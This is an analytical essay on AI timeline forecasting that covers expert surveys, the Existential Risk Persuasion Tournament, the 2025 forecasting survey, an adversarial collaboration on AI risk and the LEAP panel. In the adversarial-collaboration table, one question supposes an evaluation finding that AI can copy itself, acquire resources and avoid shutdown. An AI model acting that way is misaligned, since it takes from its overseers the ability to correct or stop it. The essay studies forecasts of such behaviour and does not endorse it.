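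Turnover among respondents is unlikely to explain why forecasts moved 13 years earlier in a single year. Many people probably did update after ChatGPT. But the surveys can't show who changed their forecasts, or whether people with weaker priors changed theirs more. Finding out requires questioning the same people repeatedly, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* does with its panel.

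### Scoring the forecasts

The first HLMI forecast that can be checked is the 10% chance by 2027. If HLMI hasn't arrived by then, that will be very weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy, because respondents thought that outcome 90% likely.

Mathematics provides a clearer test. Benjamin Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the median AI researcher surveyed in December 2024 did not expect AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each Millennium Prize problem. AI appears to have solved one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the forecast and about 28 years before the median date. By October it had solved hundreds of other open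 problems.

In 2023, researchers' combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving such problems by 2050. If the 2023 and 2024 figures are comparable, the forecast became four years less accurate shortly before the event.

Readers can infer little from a median date about how much probability a forecaster gave to the next two years, so an error of 28 years is weaker evidence against the forecaster's view than it sounds. If a forecaster expects the same chance of success every year and reaches 50% after 30 years, they give the first two years a 4.5% chance. A rival who also expects a constant yearly chance but reaches 50% after six years gives them 21%. Success within two years therefore favours the rival by a ratio of about 4.6. Someone who had thought the rival's view only 10% likely to be right should now think it 34% likely. This is a large update, but that person could still reasonably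 favour the slower view until more results came in.

The result is also only indirect evidence about HLMI, because HLMI requires machines to do physical work too. In 2023, researchers expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home in 17 years, and a proof about fluids is weak evidence about when AI will be able to do that.

The surveys' other known misses, including the one on simple Python code, are in the same direction. When asked in 2023 which existing occupation would be among the last that machines could take over, researchers most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, the fields in which AI has since advanced fastest. But a fair count of misses won't be possible until after 2028, because the 2023 respondents gave several milestones, including building a payment-processing website from scratch, at least a 50% chance of being reached by then.

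Todd also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, although he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He gave AI only a 7% chance of a comparable mathematical result by December 2027, partly because he thought solving hard problems with known answers might be much easier than finding new ideas.

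## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys did not discuss their answers with one another, so the surveys can't show whether debate would have brought them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this more directly in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It gave 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats to humanity four months to debate those threats, and offered them money for persuading each other. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

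### Participants, stages and prizes

The economist Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered research on superforecasters, began planning the tournament in 2021. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that earlier estimates of these risks were hard to compare because the people making them defined the risks differently. His team spent about six months writing definitions so that people who disagreed would be disagreeing about the same event.

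The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had four stages. Participants first forecast alone and then revised their forecasts in teams, which wrote up their members' main arguments. Experts and superforecasters began exchanging arguments only after months of work. There were 59 questions, many covering several dates, and the organisers told each person to concentrate on at least 15. There were prizes for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that helped others forecast accurately.

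The organisers classed 32 of the 80 experts as AI specialists. The others worked on nuclear, biological or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives a lot of attention to existential risk. The experts therefore probably began with higher estimates of risk than most other people in their fields.

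### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check yet

Organisers can pay forecasters for accuracy on a question that resolves in two years, but not on one about 2100. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) says that debates about the distant future tend to stall because people lack reliable ways to weigh conflicting claims. The tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts.

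Suppose a participant has to predict the median probability that a group of skilled forecasters will give to AGI by 2050. She doesn't know what they will answer, but she knows they are trying to be accurate. If she finds a good argument for 30%, she should expect many of them to find it too, so she should predict a median close to 30%. This gives her a reason to work out the answer a careful person would reach. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) tested the method by randomly assigning forecasters to different scoring rules on questions whose answers could be checked. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored directly on outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

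The method works less well when a participant thinks the group is wrong. If she believes the probability is 30% but has learned that the others say 10%, she earns more by predicting 10%. Her score then depends on how well she knows the group's opinion, and even if the group is badly mistaken, the prize goes to whoever predicts its answer most accurately.

In the tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. This might mean they had better judgment in general. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. These worried participants may have known less about the others, which would lower their reciprocal scores even if they were right about AI.

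### Forecasts of advanced AI

Two questions bore directly on timelines. One asked when a single, publicly known AI system would meet four conditions:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to expose it as a machine
- answer questions well across many fields of expertise
- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play

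The other question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. The medians below, as of 31 October 2022, come from Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% interval for that date | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
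| Number answering | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Number answering | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |

The AI specialists' 9% is the median of only five forecasts, so replacing one forecaster could have changed it a lot. The superforecasters' figures are more reliable, but they come from only about a third of the superforecasters who took part.

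If we take the medians at face value, the groups disagreed more about whether AGI would come soon than about whether it would come this century. The specialists' odds on AGI were about ten times the superforecasters' odds for 2030, about three times for 2050, and a little over twice for 2100. Comparing percentage points would hide this, because the gap is 8 points for 2030 and 12 for 2100.

Many more people answered a post-tournament survey, which offered no prizes. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world just as profoundly. The median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13% among 78 superforecasters, 25% among 59 experts, and 20% among the 23 of those experts who specialised in AI. The superforecasters' 13% for 2070 is lower than their 20.5% for 2050 in the table, perhaps because the survey's definition is harder to meet than the table's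 criterion, a statement from Bostrom.

Definitions can't explain all the inconsistencies. The median expert gave a 16% chance that world output would, in some year before 2070, exceed its previous record by more than 15%, but only a 10% chance that this would happen by 2100, although a later deadline can only make it more likely. Hadshar also found that about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least an even chance, while 38% agreed with a statement that it would arrive by the end of 2072. As in the AI Impacts surveys, some participants seem to have worked out their answers only when asked, even after spending four months on related questions.

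### What each side argued

People with shorter timelines pointed to the language models and image generators of the previous two years. They thought developers might reach AGI mainly by training larger models with more computing power, and that wars could speed this up by starting an arms race. They also cited people who had studied the question closely, including Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential Open Philanthropy report on timelines and had recently moved her forecast earlier.

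People with longer timelines replied that larger models might not be enough without new ideas. They expected the last part of the problem to be the hardest, as with driverless cars, and doubted that developers could find enough training data or keep increasing their spending so quickly. They also thought wars, recessions, regulation or a catastrophe might interrupt research. Some noted that one system had to meet all four conditions for advanced AI, including playing an old video game that developers might never bother to teach a powerful model.

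One team attributed its disagreement to "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". This is largely a disagreement about priors. Forecasters who take the long view treat 75 years of missed predictions as the relevant record, while those who project from recent trends give most weight to the last few years because the methods have changed.

The two sides also interpreted some of the same facts differently. DeepMind's model Gato could perform many unrelated tasks, which some people took as proof that one system can generalise, while others still expected generalisation to be very difficult. Some participants deferred to Metaculus because of its good record, while others discounted it because they thought its users were too optimistic about technology. Repeating these facts to the other side would have done little to bring the two closer, for much the same reason that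 Ana and Ben could not settle their disagreement by watching more indicators.

### How far the forecasts moved

The superforecasters moved closer to one another. The standard deviation of their dates for advanced AI fell by 38% during the tournament, and that of their forecasts about Bostrom fell by 42%. The AI specialists moved apart, with standard deviations on the same two questions rising by 35% and 207%.

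One person could have caused the 207% increase. If five specialists start at 5%, 8%, 9%, 10% and 12%, and the one at 12% moves to 25% while the others stay where they are, the standard deviation triples and the median remains 9%.

A smaller spread within one group doesn't show that the group has moved towards the other group or towards the truth. Superforecasters may have come to agree more because their teammates had good arguments, or because people in a team tend to drift towards its average. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views on existential threats. At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI about a 0.4% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%.

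Agreement about timelines would not have closed that gap. In the survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster's estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction rose only from 0.38% to 1% when superforecasters were asked to assume AGI by 2070. Even if an expert had persuaded a superforecaster that AGI would arrive decades earlier than expected, most of their disagreement about its dangers could have remained.

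### Why argument changed so little

The superforecasters may have had strong priors based on AI's past failures. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He recalls that many of his fellow superforecasters saw recent progress as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and says he found no way to get them to look more closely. People who estimated a higher risk from AI also tended to estimate higher risks from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This suggests that some of the disagreement came from general beliefs about how fragile the world is, which an argument about language models would hardly change.

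A forecaster with such a prior could take an argument seriously and still appear not to have changed their mind. Someone who starts at 1% for AGI by 2030 and accepts that an argument triples the odds ends at about 3%. To reach the specialists' 9%, they would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10, which would take nearly six indicators in a row in the two-group example. Forecasters can learn from debate about evidence they had missed, but debate doesn't produce new test results.

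OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the forecasts closed, and GPT-4 the following March. When the institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, most of them kept their earlier forecasts. This is better evidence of strong priors than anything in the tournament itself, but the sample was small, and the participants may instead have a habit of discounting unwelcome evidence.

Distrust may also have made persuasion harder. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with, and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he met only a small fraction of the participants. Experts also had reason to doubt the superforecasters, who had earned their reputations mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects or distant dates. If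 each group gave the other's reports little weight, they could have kept disagreeing in the way O'Connor and Weatherall describe. But this evidence is anecdotal, and nobody tested whether participants would have accepted the same argument from someone on their own side.

Many participants also engaged less than the organisers had hoped. According to one commenter on the institute's announcement, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. One former participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast, often waiting more than a week for feedback, and hardly getting to know their teammates, who were mostly anonymous. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions, and would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

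The Forecasting Research Institute tried more engagement in 2023, in a follow-up where 22 people mainly searched for questions that could settle the dispute. Over eight weeks, which included video calls, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median person worried about AI spent 31. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, but they barely converged. Low effort can therefore explain some of the lack of persuasion in 2022, but probably not most of it.

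Another possibility is that participants had little reason to change their forecasts, because the evidence they discussed was about equally likely whichever side was right. The commenter who gave the dropout rates also quotes the tournament's report, which describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the people most and least worried about AI. *The Extinction Tournament* quotes a similar finding, that the two groups hardly differed in their forecasts of AI benchmark scores for 2030. If both sides expect the same score, seeing it should not change anyone's mind about who is right.

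But an indicator can be useful even when people's forecasts of it are similar. In the two-group example, a person who gives Fast a 60% chance forecasts an indicator at 52%, and a person who gives it 10% forecasts 42%. With only a few dozen people answering, an observer could easily miss that 10-point difference, but with enough such indicators, the observer would be able to tell Fast from Slow.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues favour a psychological explanation. They think participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future because nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

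That pattern could arise with or without bias. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only in the 2040s should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100, however carefully they reason. Asking participants in advance how likely each result was would have helped to distinguish the explanations. The most plausible explanation combines firm priors with evidence that barely favoured either side, since together these would have kept participants disagreeing even in the better-organised follow-up.

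### Accuracy on the questions that have resolved

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute counts 172 questions, apparently because it treats each date as a separate question. In the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the AI results stand out because both groups had thought them unlikely. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains exam questions on many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

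| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | AI specialists' probability | Likelihood ratio in the specialists' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The specialists did better on all four, although they were surprised too. The groups had expected nearly the same scores by 2030, so they evidently agreed more about the most likely path of progress than about the chance of much faster progress.

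The Olympiad result slightly overstates the specialists' advantage, because questions that resolve early favour people who expected fast progress. If AI had failed in 2025, the Olympiad question would have stayed open.

The bigger difficulty is that the four results are related. Language models improved faster than either group expected, and this probably affected all four. If the results were independent, we could multiply their likelihood ratios and get about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists' view of AI progress. Someone who had given that view a 10% chance of being the better one should then give it 88%. If the four together carry only as much information as one typical question among them, the ratio is about 2.8 to 1, and the same person should end at 24%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, but four results are too few to tell where.

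Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The difference between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology, where they had also expected faster change. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

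A general prior that technology changes slowly would have helped on climate and hurt on AI. Individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that predicted no change or a continuation of current trends, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A superforecaster's good overall score may be weak support for their AI timeline, since they may have earned it on questions where slow change was the safe answer.

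The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. The participants' disagreement helped, because combining forecasts improves accuracy when people make different mistakes that partly cancel out. If everyone had adopted one group's view, their mistakes would have been more alike and would have cancelled out less.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

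The institute also compared participants' accuracy on resolved questions with their estimates of existential risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This evidence is weaker than it may appear. It concerns the risk of catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether people with shorter AI timelines were more accurate. Most of the 38 questions were not about AI, and with so few questions, luck has a large effect on anyone's score. With 169 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.15 away from zero to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and some long-run view were 0.4, but lasting skill accounted for only a tenth of the variation in people's scores. The measured correlation would then be about 0.13 and would probably not be significant.

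More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. If he has, the result will favor the AI specialists, who gave this a 9% probability, over the superforecasters, who gave it 1%, by a likelihood ratio of 9. If he hasn't, it will favor the superforecasters by a ratio of only 0.99/0.91, or 1.09, which is no more than a single year without AGI provided in the earlier example.

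## Whether people with short and long timelines predict different near-term events

Participants in the 2022 tournament disagreed about AI's dangers but made similar forecasts of its test scores, so the scores could do little to settle their dispute. People who expect AGI in 2030 may likewise make similar near-term forecasts to people who expect it in 2060. If both groups give next year's events the same probabilities, the likelihood ratios are one and the events can't show who is right.

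### The 2025 forecasting survey

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest and the AI Futures Project invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents over about seven weeks. Most heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, describes the respondents as fairly junior, since 73% had some experience in AI but most of those had five years or less.

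The organisers also asked by what year HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing. They defined HLMI as AI that does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people, which is easier to achieve than the AI Impacts version because it excludes physical work. Half of the respondents gave a year no later than 2030, and 90% of them gave one no later than 2040.

| Question | Figure when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
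|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks, where 1 matches an expert's solution | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
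| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts were close on most of the benchmarks. The error on Cybench was large, partly because the organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The revenue figure they gave was also out of date, but that explains less of the error on revenue. Epoch AI calculates that the true starting point was about $6.4 billion, so even a forecast that revenue would triple from there would have been only $19.2 billion. Respondents were also overconfident about revenue. Their 80% intervals contained the true figure only 58% of the time, compared with 87% for SWE-bench.

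While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it scored about 24% on FrontierMath. That was higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. The median among people who answered afterwards was somewhat above the eventual score. This looks like forecasters with weak priors updating a little too far on one striking result, although the early and late respondents were different people.

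### Why similar accuracy settles little

Epoch AI compared the accuracy of people who expected HLMI by 2030 with that of people who expected it later. On the five benchmarks, the earlier group had a mean score of −0.014 and the later group 0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 39% of the time. A rough calculation from these figures gives a 95% interval from an advantage of 0.24 for the later group to an advantage of 0.09 for the earlier group. A large difference in accuracy is therefore unlikely, but a small one in either direction is possible.

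The comparison is also limited because scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together, as with the tournament's AI results, so they count for fewer than five independent observations. The "later" group also contained few people with long timelines. About four-fifths of the group expected HLMI by 2040, which leaves at most about 40 respondents who expected it after that. The result therefore doesn't show how people who expect HLMI around 2030 compare with people who expect it around 2060.

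Two groups can also make different predictions and be equally accurate. People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. Suppose their forecasts for FrontierMath centred on 45% and the other group's on 35%, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 points. The actual score of 40.7% would be only 1.03 times as likely under the first group's forecast as under the second's, because it fell almost halfway between them. A score of 70% would have been 3.8 times as likely, so the question could have distinguished the groups even though that year's result did not.

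AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that the respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median HLMI date of 2030, which would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. But the people who expected HLMI later were about as accurate, so the same reasoning would also support their dates. Three of the project's own staff, who generally have short timelines, finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Each did worst on a benchmark where they had overestimated progress.

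### Agreeing about benchmarks but not about AGI

A person can have long timelines without expecting AI's benchmark scores to rise slowly. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about how far away AGI is.

Suppose two camps both give AI an 80% chance of mastering a set of software tasks by 2028, but disagree about what that would mean.

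| | Short-timeline camp | Long-timeline camp | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2035 if AI masters the tasks | 60% | 12% | 48 |
| Chance of AGI by 2035 if it doesn't | 10% | 2% | 8 |
| Chance of AGI by 2035 before the result | 50% | 10% | 40 |

If AI masters the tasks, both camps will think AGI by 2035 more likely, and the gap between them will grow from 40 points to 48. An observer who can't decide between the camps should remain undecided, because both gave this result an 80% chance, but should raise their own forecast for AGI from 30% to 36%. If AI fails, the gap will shrink to 8 points. The average of the two gaps, weighted by their probabilities, is still 40 points. The camps can expect a result to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely it is.

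Real forecasts can show a similar pattern. In a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and the public gave forecasts only half an hour apart for the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. But their forecasts of when that length would reach eight hours were nine years apart.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

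*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's 2023 follow-up to the tournament. The institute designed it to find questions whose answers would teach opposing camps something. It recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and had explained their forecasts well. It also recruited 11 people whom it expected to give AI more than a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by then, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. This second group consisted of AI safety researchers and other well-informed researchers, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

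Over eight weeks, the organisers and participants produced about 250 ideas for questions. Participants then forecast 33 of them in about ten minutes each and four in more depth. For each event, they estimated how likely it was and how dangerous they would consider AI if it happened.

The project was about risk, so it bears on timelines only indirectly. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. They disagreed more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group.

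The table gives group medians for some of the questions, with the likelihood ratios that follow from them. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Probability: concerned, sceptics | Likelihood ratio for the concerned group if it happens | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens, if not | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens, if not |
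|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government requires tests before companies deploy AI | 80%, 10% | 8 | 21%, 21% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25%, 10% | 2.5 | 25%, 25% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5%, 2% | 5.8 | 40%, 19% | 0.20%, 0.12% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25 | 25%, 23% | 1.0%, 0.10% |
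| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 0.5 | 20%, 24% | 0.12%, 0.10% |

The first row shows that people can disagree sharply about an event and still learn nothing from it about their main dispute. The two groups had very different expectations of the US government, but neither group's median estimate of risk depended on what the government did. In the last row, the sceptics thought the advance in AI was more likely than the other group did. The mathematical results of 2026 surprised most forecasters but would probably have done little to settle this dispute.

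The METR question reduced the expected disagreement between the groups the most. Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant and calculated how far apart each pair should expect to be after learning the answer. The median pair started 22.7 points apart and could expect to end about 21.5 points apart, a reduction of roughly 5%. The concerned member of that pair would raise their forecast to 30.5% if METR made the finding and lower it to 19.4% if it did not, while the sceptic would stay near 0.2% either way. The gap should shrink on average only because the sceptic gives the finding a 15% chance and the concerned member gives it 31.5%. The calculation uses both probabilities, so it gives more weight than the concerned member does to the outcome that would lower the concerned member's forecast.

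A sceptic who starts at 0.1% can't expect to move far, which makes five per cent less small than it sounds. Under the rules of probability, they can give at most a 10% chance to later raising their estimate to 1% or more. If METR did make the finding, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold. Rosenberg and colleagues also didn't ask how participants would respond to several surprising events together, which might have a larger effect.

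Among the questions that would resolve by 2030, each group expected to learn most from whether people like themselves changed their minds. For the sceptics, this meant the median superforecaster raising the probability of extinction from AI to at least 5%. For the concerned group, it meant at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI behave as people intend, halving their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. The median sceptic would not change their own forecast if the researchers did this. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned forecaster, learning whether the researchers had halved their estimates would widen the disagreement by about 10% on average, because the researchers would probably not do so and the concerned forecaster would then become slightly more worried.

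It isn't unusual for opponents to keep their views after working together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars asked about adversarial collaborations they had taken part in, about 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

### What AI 2027 and its critics have in common

AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology" are two of the best-known opposing forecasts of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who worked on AI 2027, expect AI to transform the world within about a decade. In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect it to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In July 2025, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

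Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* sets out what the two sides agreed on. Both thought AI might outscore the best humans by 2027 or 2028 on all the capability benchmarks that leading companies were then reporting, but neither would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They also thought "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can but faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029. They agreed that if it arrived and came into use within a decade, its effects would not be normal at all.

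Both sides also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. It is debatable whether AI's mathematical results of 2026 count as independent science, but if they do, they surprised both sides equally and give no reason to prefer either.

Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are a poor measure of the skills they are meant to test. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The AI 2027 group agrees that test scores exaggerate how useful AI is, but thinks the exaggeration is smaller and treats RE-Bench as important evidence about when AI will automate AI research. The high RE-Bench score in 2025 could therefore make the AI 2027 group more confident in early AGI while barely changing Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

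They also disagree about what would happen after AI automated AI research. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect progress to accelerate dramatically, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to run into other limits, such as a shortage of real-world data. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does begin to improve itself in this way. Such self-improvement would be strong evidence, but if Kokotajlo and his colleagues are right, it would come shortly before AGI and leave little time to act. Both sides therefore want researchers to develop measures that could distinguish between their views sooner.

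### Choosing questions that discriminate early

Measures of how useful AI is in real work are better candidates than additional benchmarks for questions on which the two groups would disagree. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. However, AI revenue in 2025 rose faster than even a group with mostly short timelines had expected. Revenue also depends on prices and competition, so it is an imperfect measure of what AI can do.

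The AI Futures Project favours coding uplift, which measures how much AI speeds up programmers' work. METR's time horizon measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes at a stated success rate. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) argues that forecasters can more easily judge the uplift that would correspond to fully automated coding than the time horizon that would. Measuring uplift also tests the disputed claim that high scores lead to faster work, if researchers measure the work instead of asking programmers for impressions.

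The camps need to agree in advance on what the answer to a forecasting question would mean. Participants in the adversarial collaboration considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%, and such a large gap would normally make it an excellent question. But across both groups, ten people would have taken such growth as a sign of greater danger, eight would have taken it as a sign of less, and four would not have changed their estimates.

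A good question also needs an answer that both sides will accept. The sceptics found questions that depended on alignment researchers' opinions of little use. A fixed measurement would have avoided this problem, but measurements can change too. The maintainers of OSWorld altered most of its tasks in July 2025, in the middle of the forecasting year, and OpenAI stopped rating the risk of persuasion before the organisers could resolve their question about it.

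Finally, a question is more useful if either answer would be informative. On the METR question, the finding would favour the concerned group by 25 to 1, but its absence would favour the sceptics by only 1.3 to 1. Suppose the short-timeline camp gives a 60% chance, and the long-timeline camp 20%, that a controlled trial next year will find that AI doubles the speed of real research projects. A positive result would favour the first camp by 3 to 1, and a negative one would favour the second by 2 to 1. If the short-timeline camp is right and the trials are independent, someone who starts at 9 to 1 against that camp would need about six such trials to reach even odds, compared with 27 of the monthly indicators in the two-group example.

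## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025–2026

AI Impacts' published dates come from a different set of respondents each time, so a change in those dates doesn't show how individuals changed their minds. AI Impacts did match some people's 2022 answers to their 2016 answers, but that allows only one comparison, over six years. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people questions about once a month. The institute plans to run LEAP for at least three years, and in spring 2026 it repeated one of the panel's early questions for the first time.

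### Who answers and how many stay

The 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, or waves, include 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they invited widely cited authors, technical staff at leading AI companies and researchers at think tanks. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also take part.

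Each wave's survey has five or six questions. Experts earn about $167 for completing it, and the institute adds prizes for accurate forecasts and good written explanations. In the early waves, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on a survey and the median expert spent 44, or about eight minutes per question.

People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the experts invited to join the panel but 28% of those who responded. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results barely changed. Weighting can't correct for traits they didn't measure, such as interest in AI forecasting.

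The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the second wave, and the public sample had shrunk much faster than the superforecaster sample. The institute repeated a question in Wave 8, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered it both times. Comparing only those people's answers keeps departures from being mistaken for changes of mind, but it can't show what the people who left now think.

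### AGI dates and other forecasts from spring 2026

Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A footnote in the institute's post gives a stricter standard, under which the system must beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

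The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and in what year this would happen if it did. It did not ask directly when AGI would exist.

| Median forecast, Wave 8 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% | Not published |
| Year in which they agree, if they do | 2050 | 2047 | Not published |
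| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which that length reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The AGI dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the unconditional dates would be later. Someone who held all of the experts' median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by about 2057.

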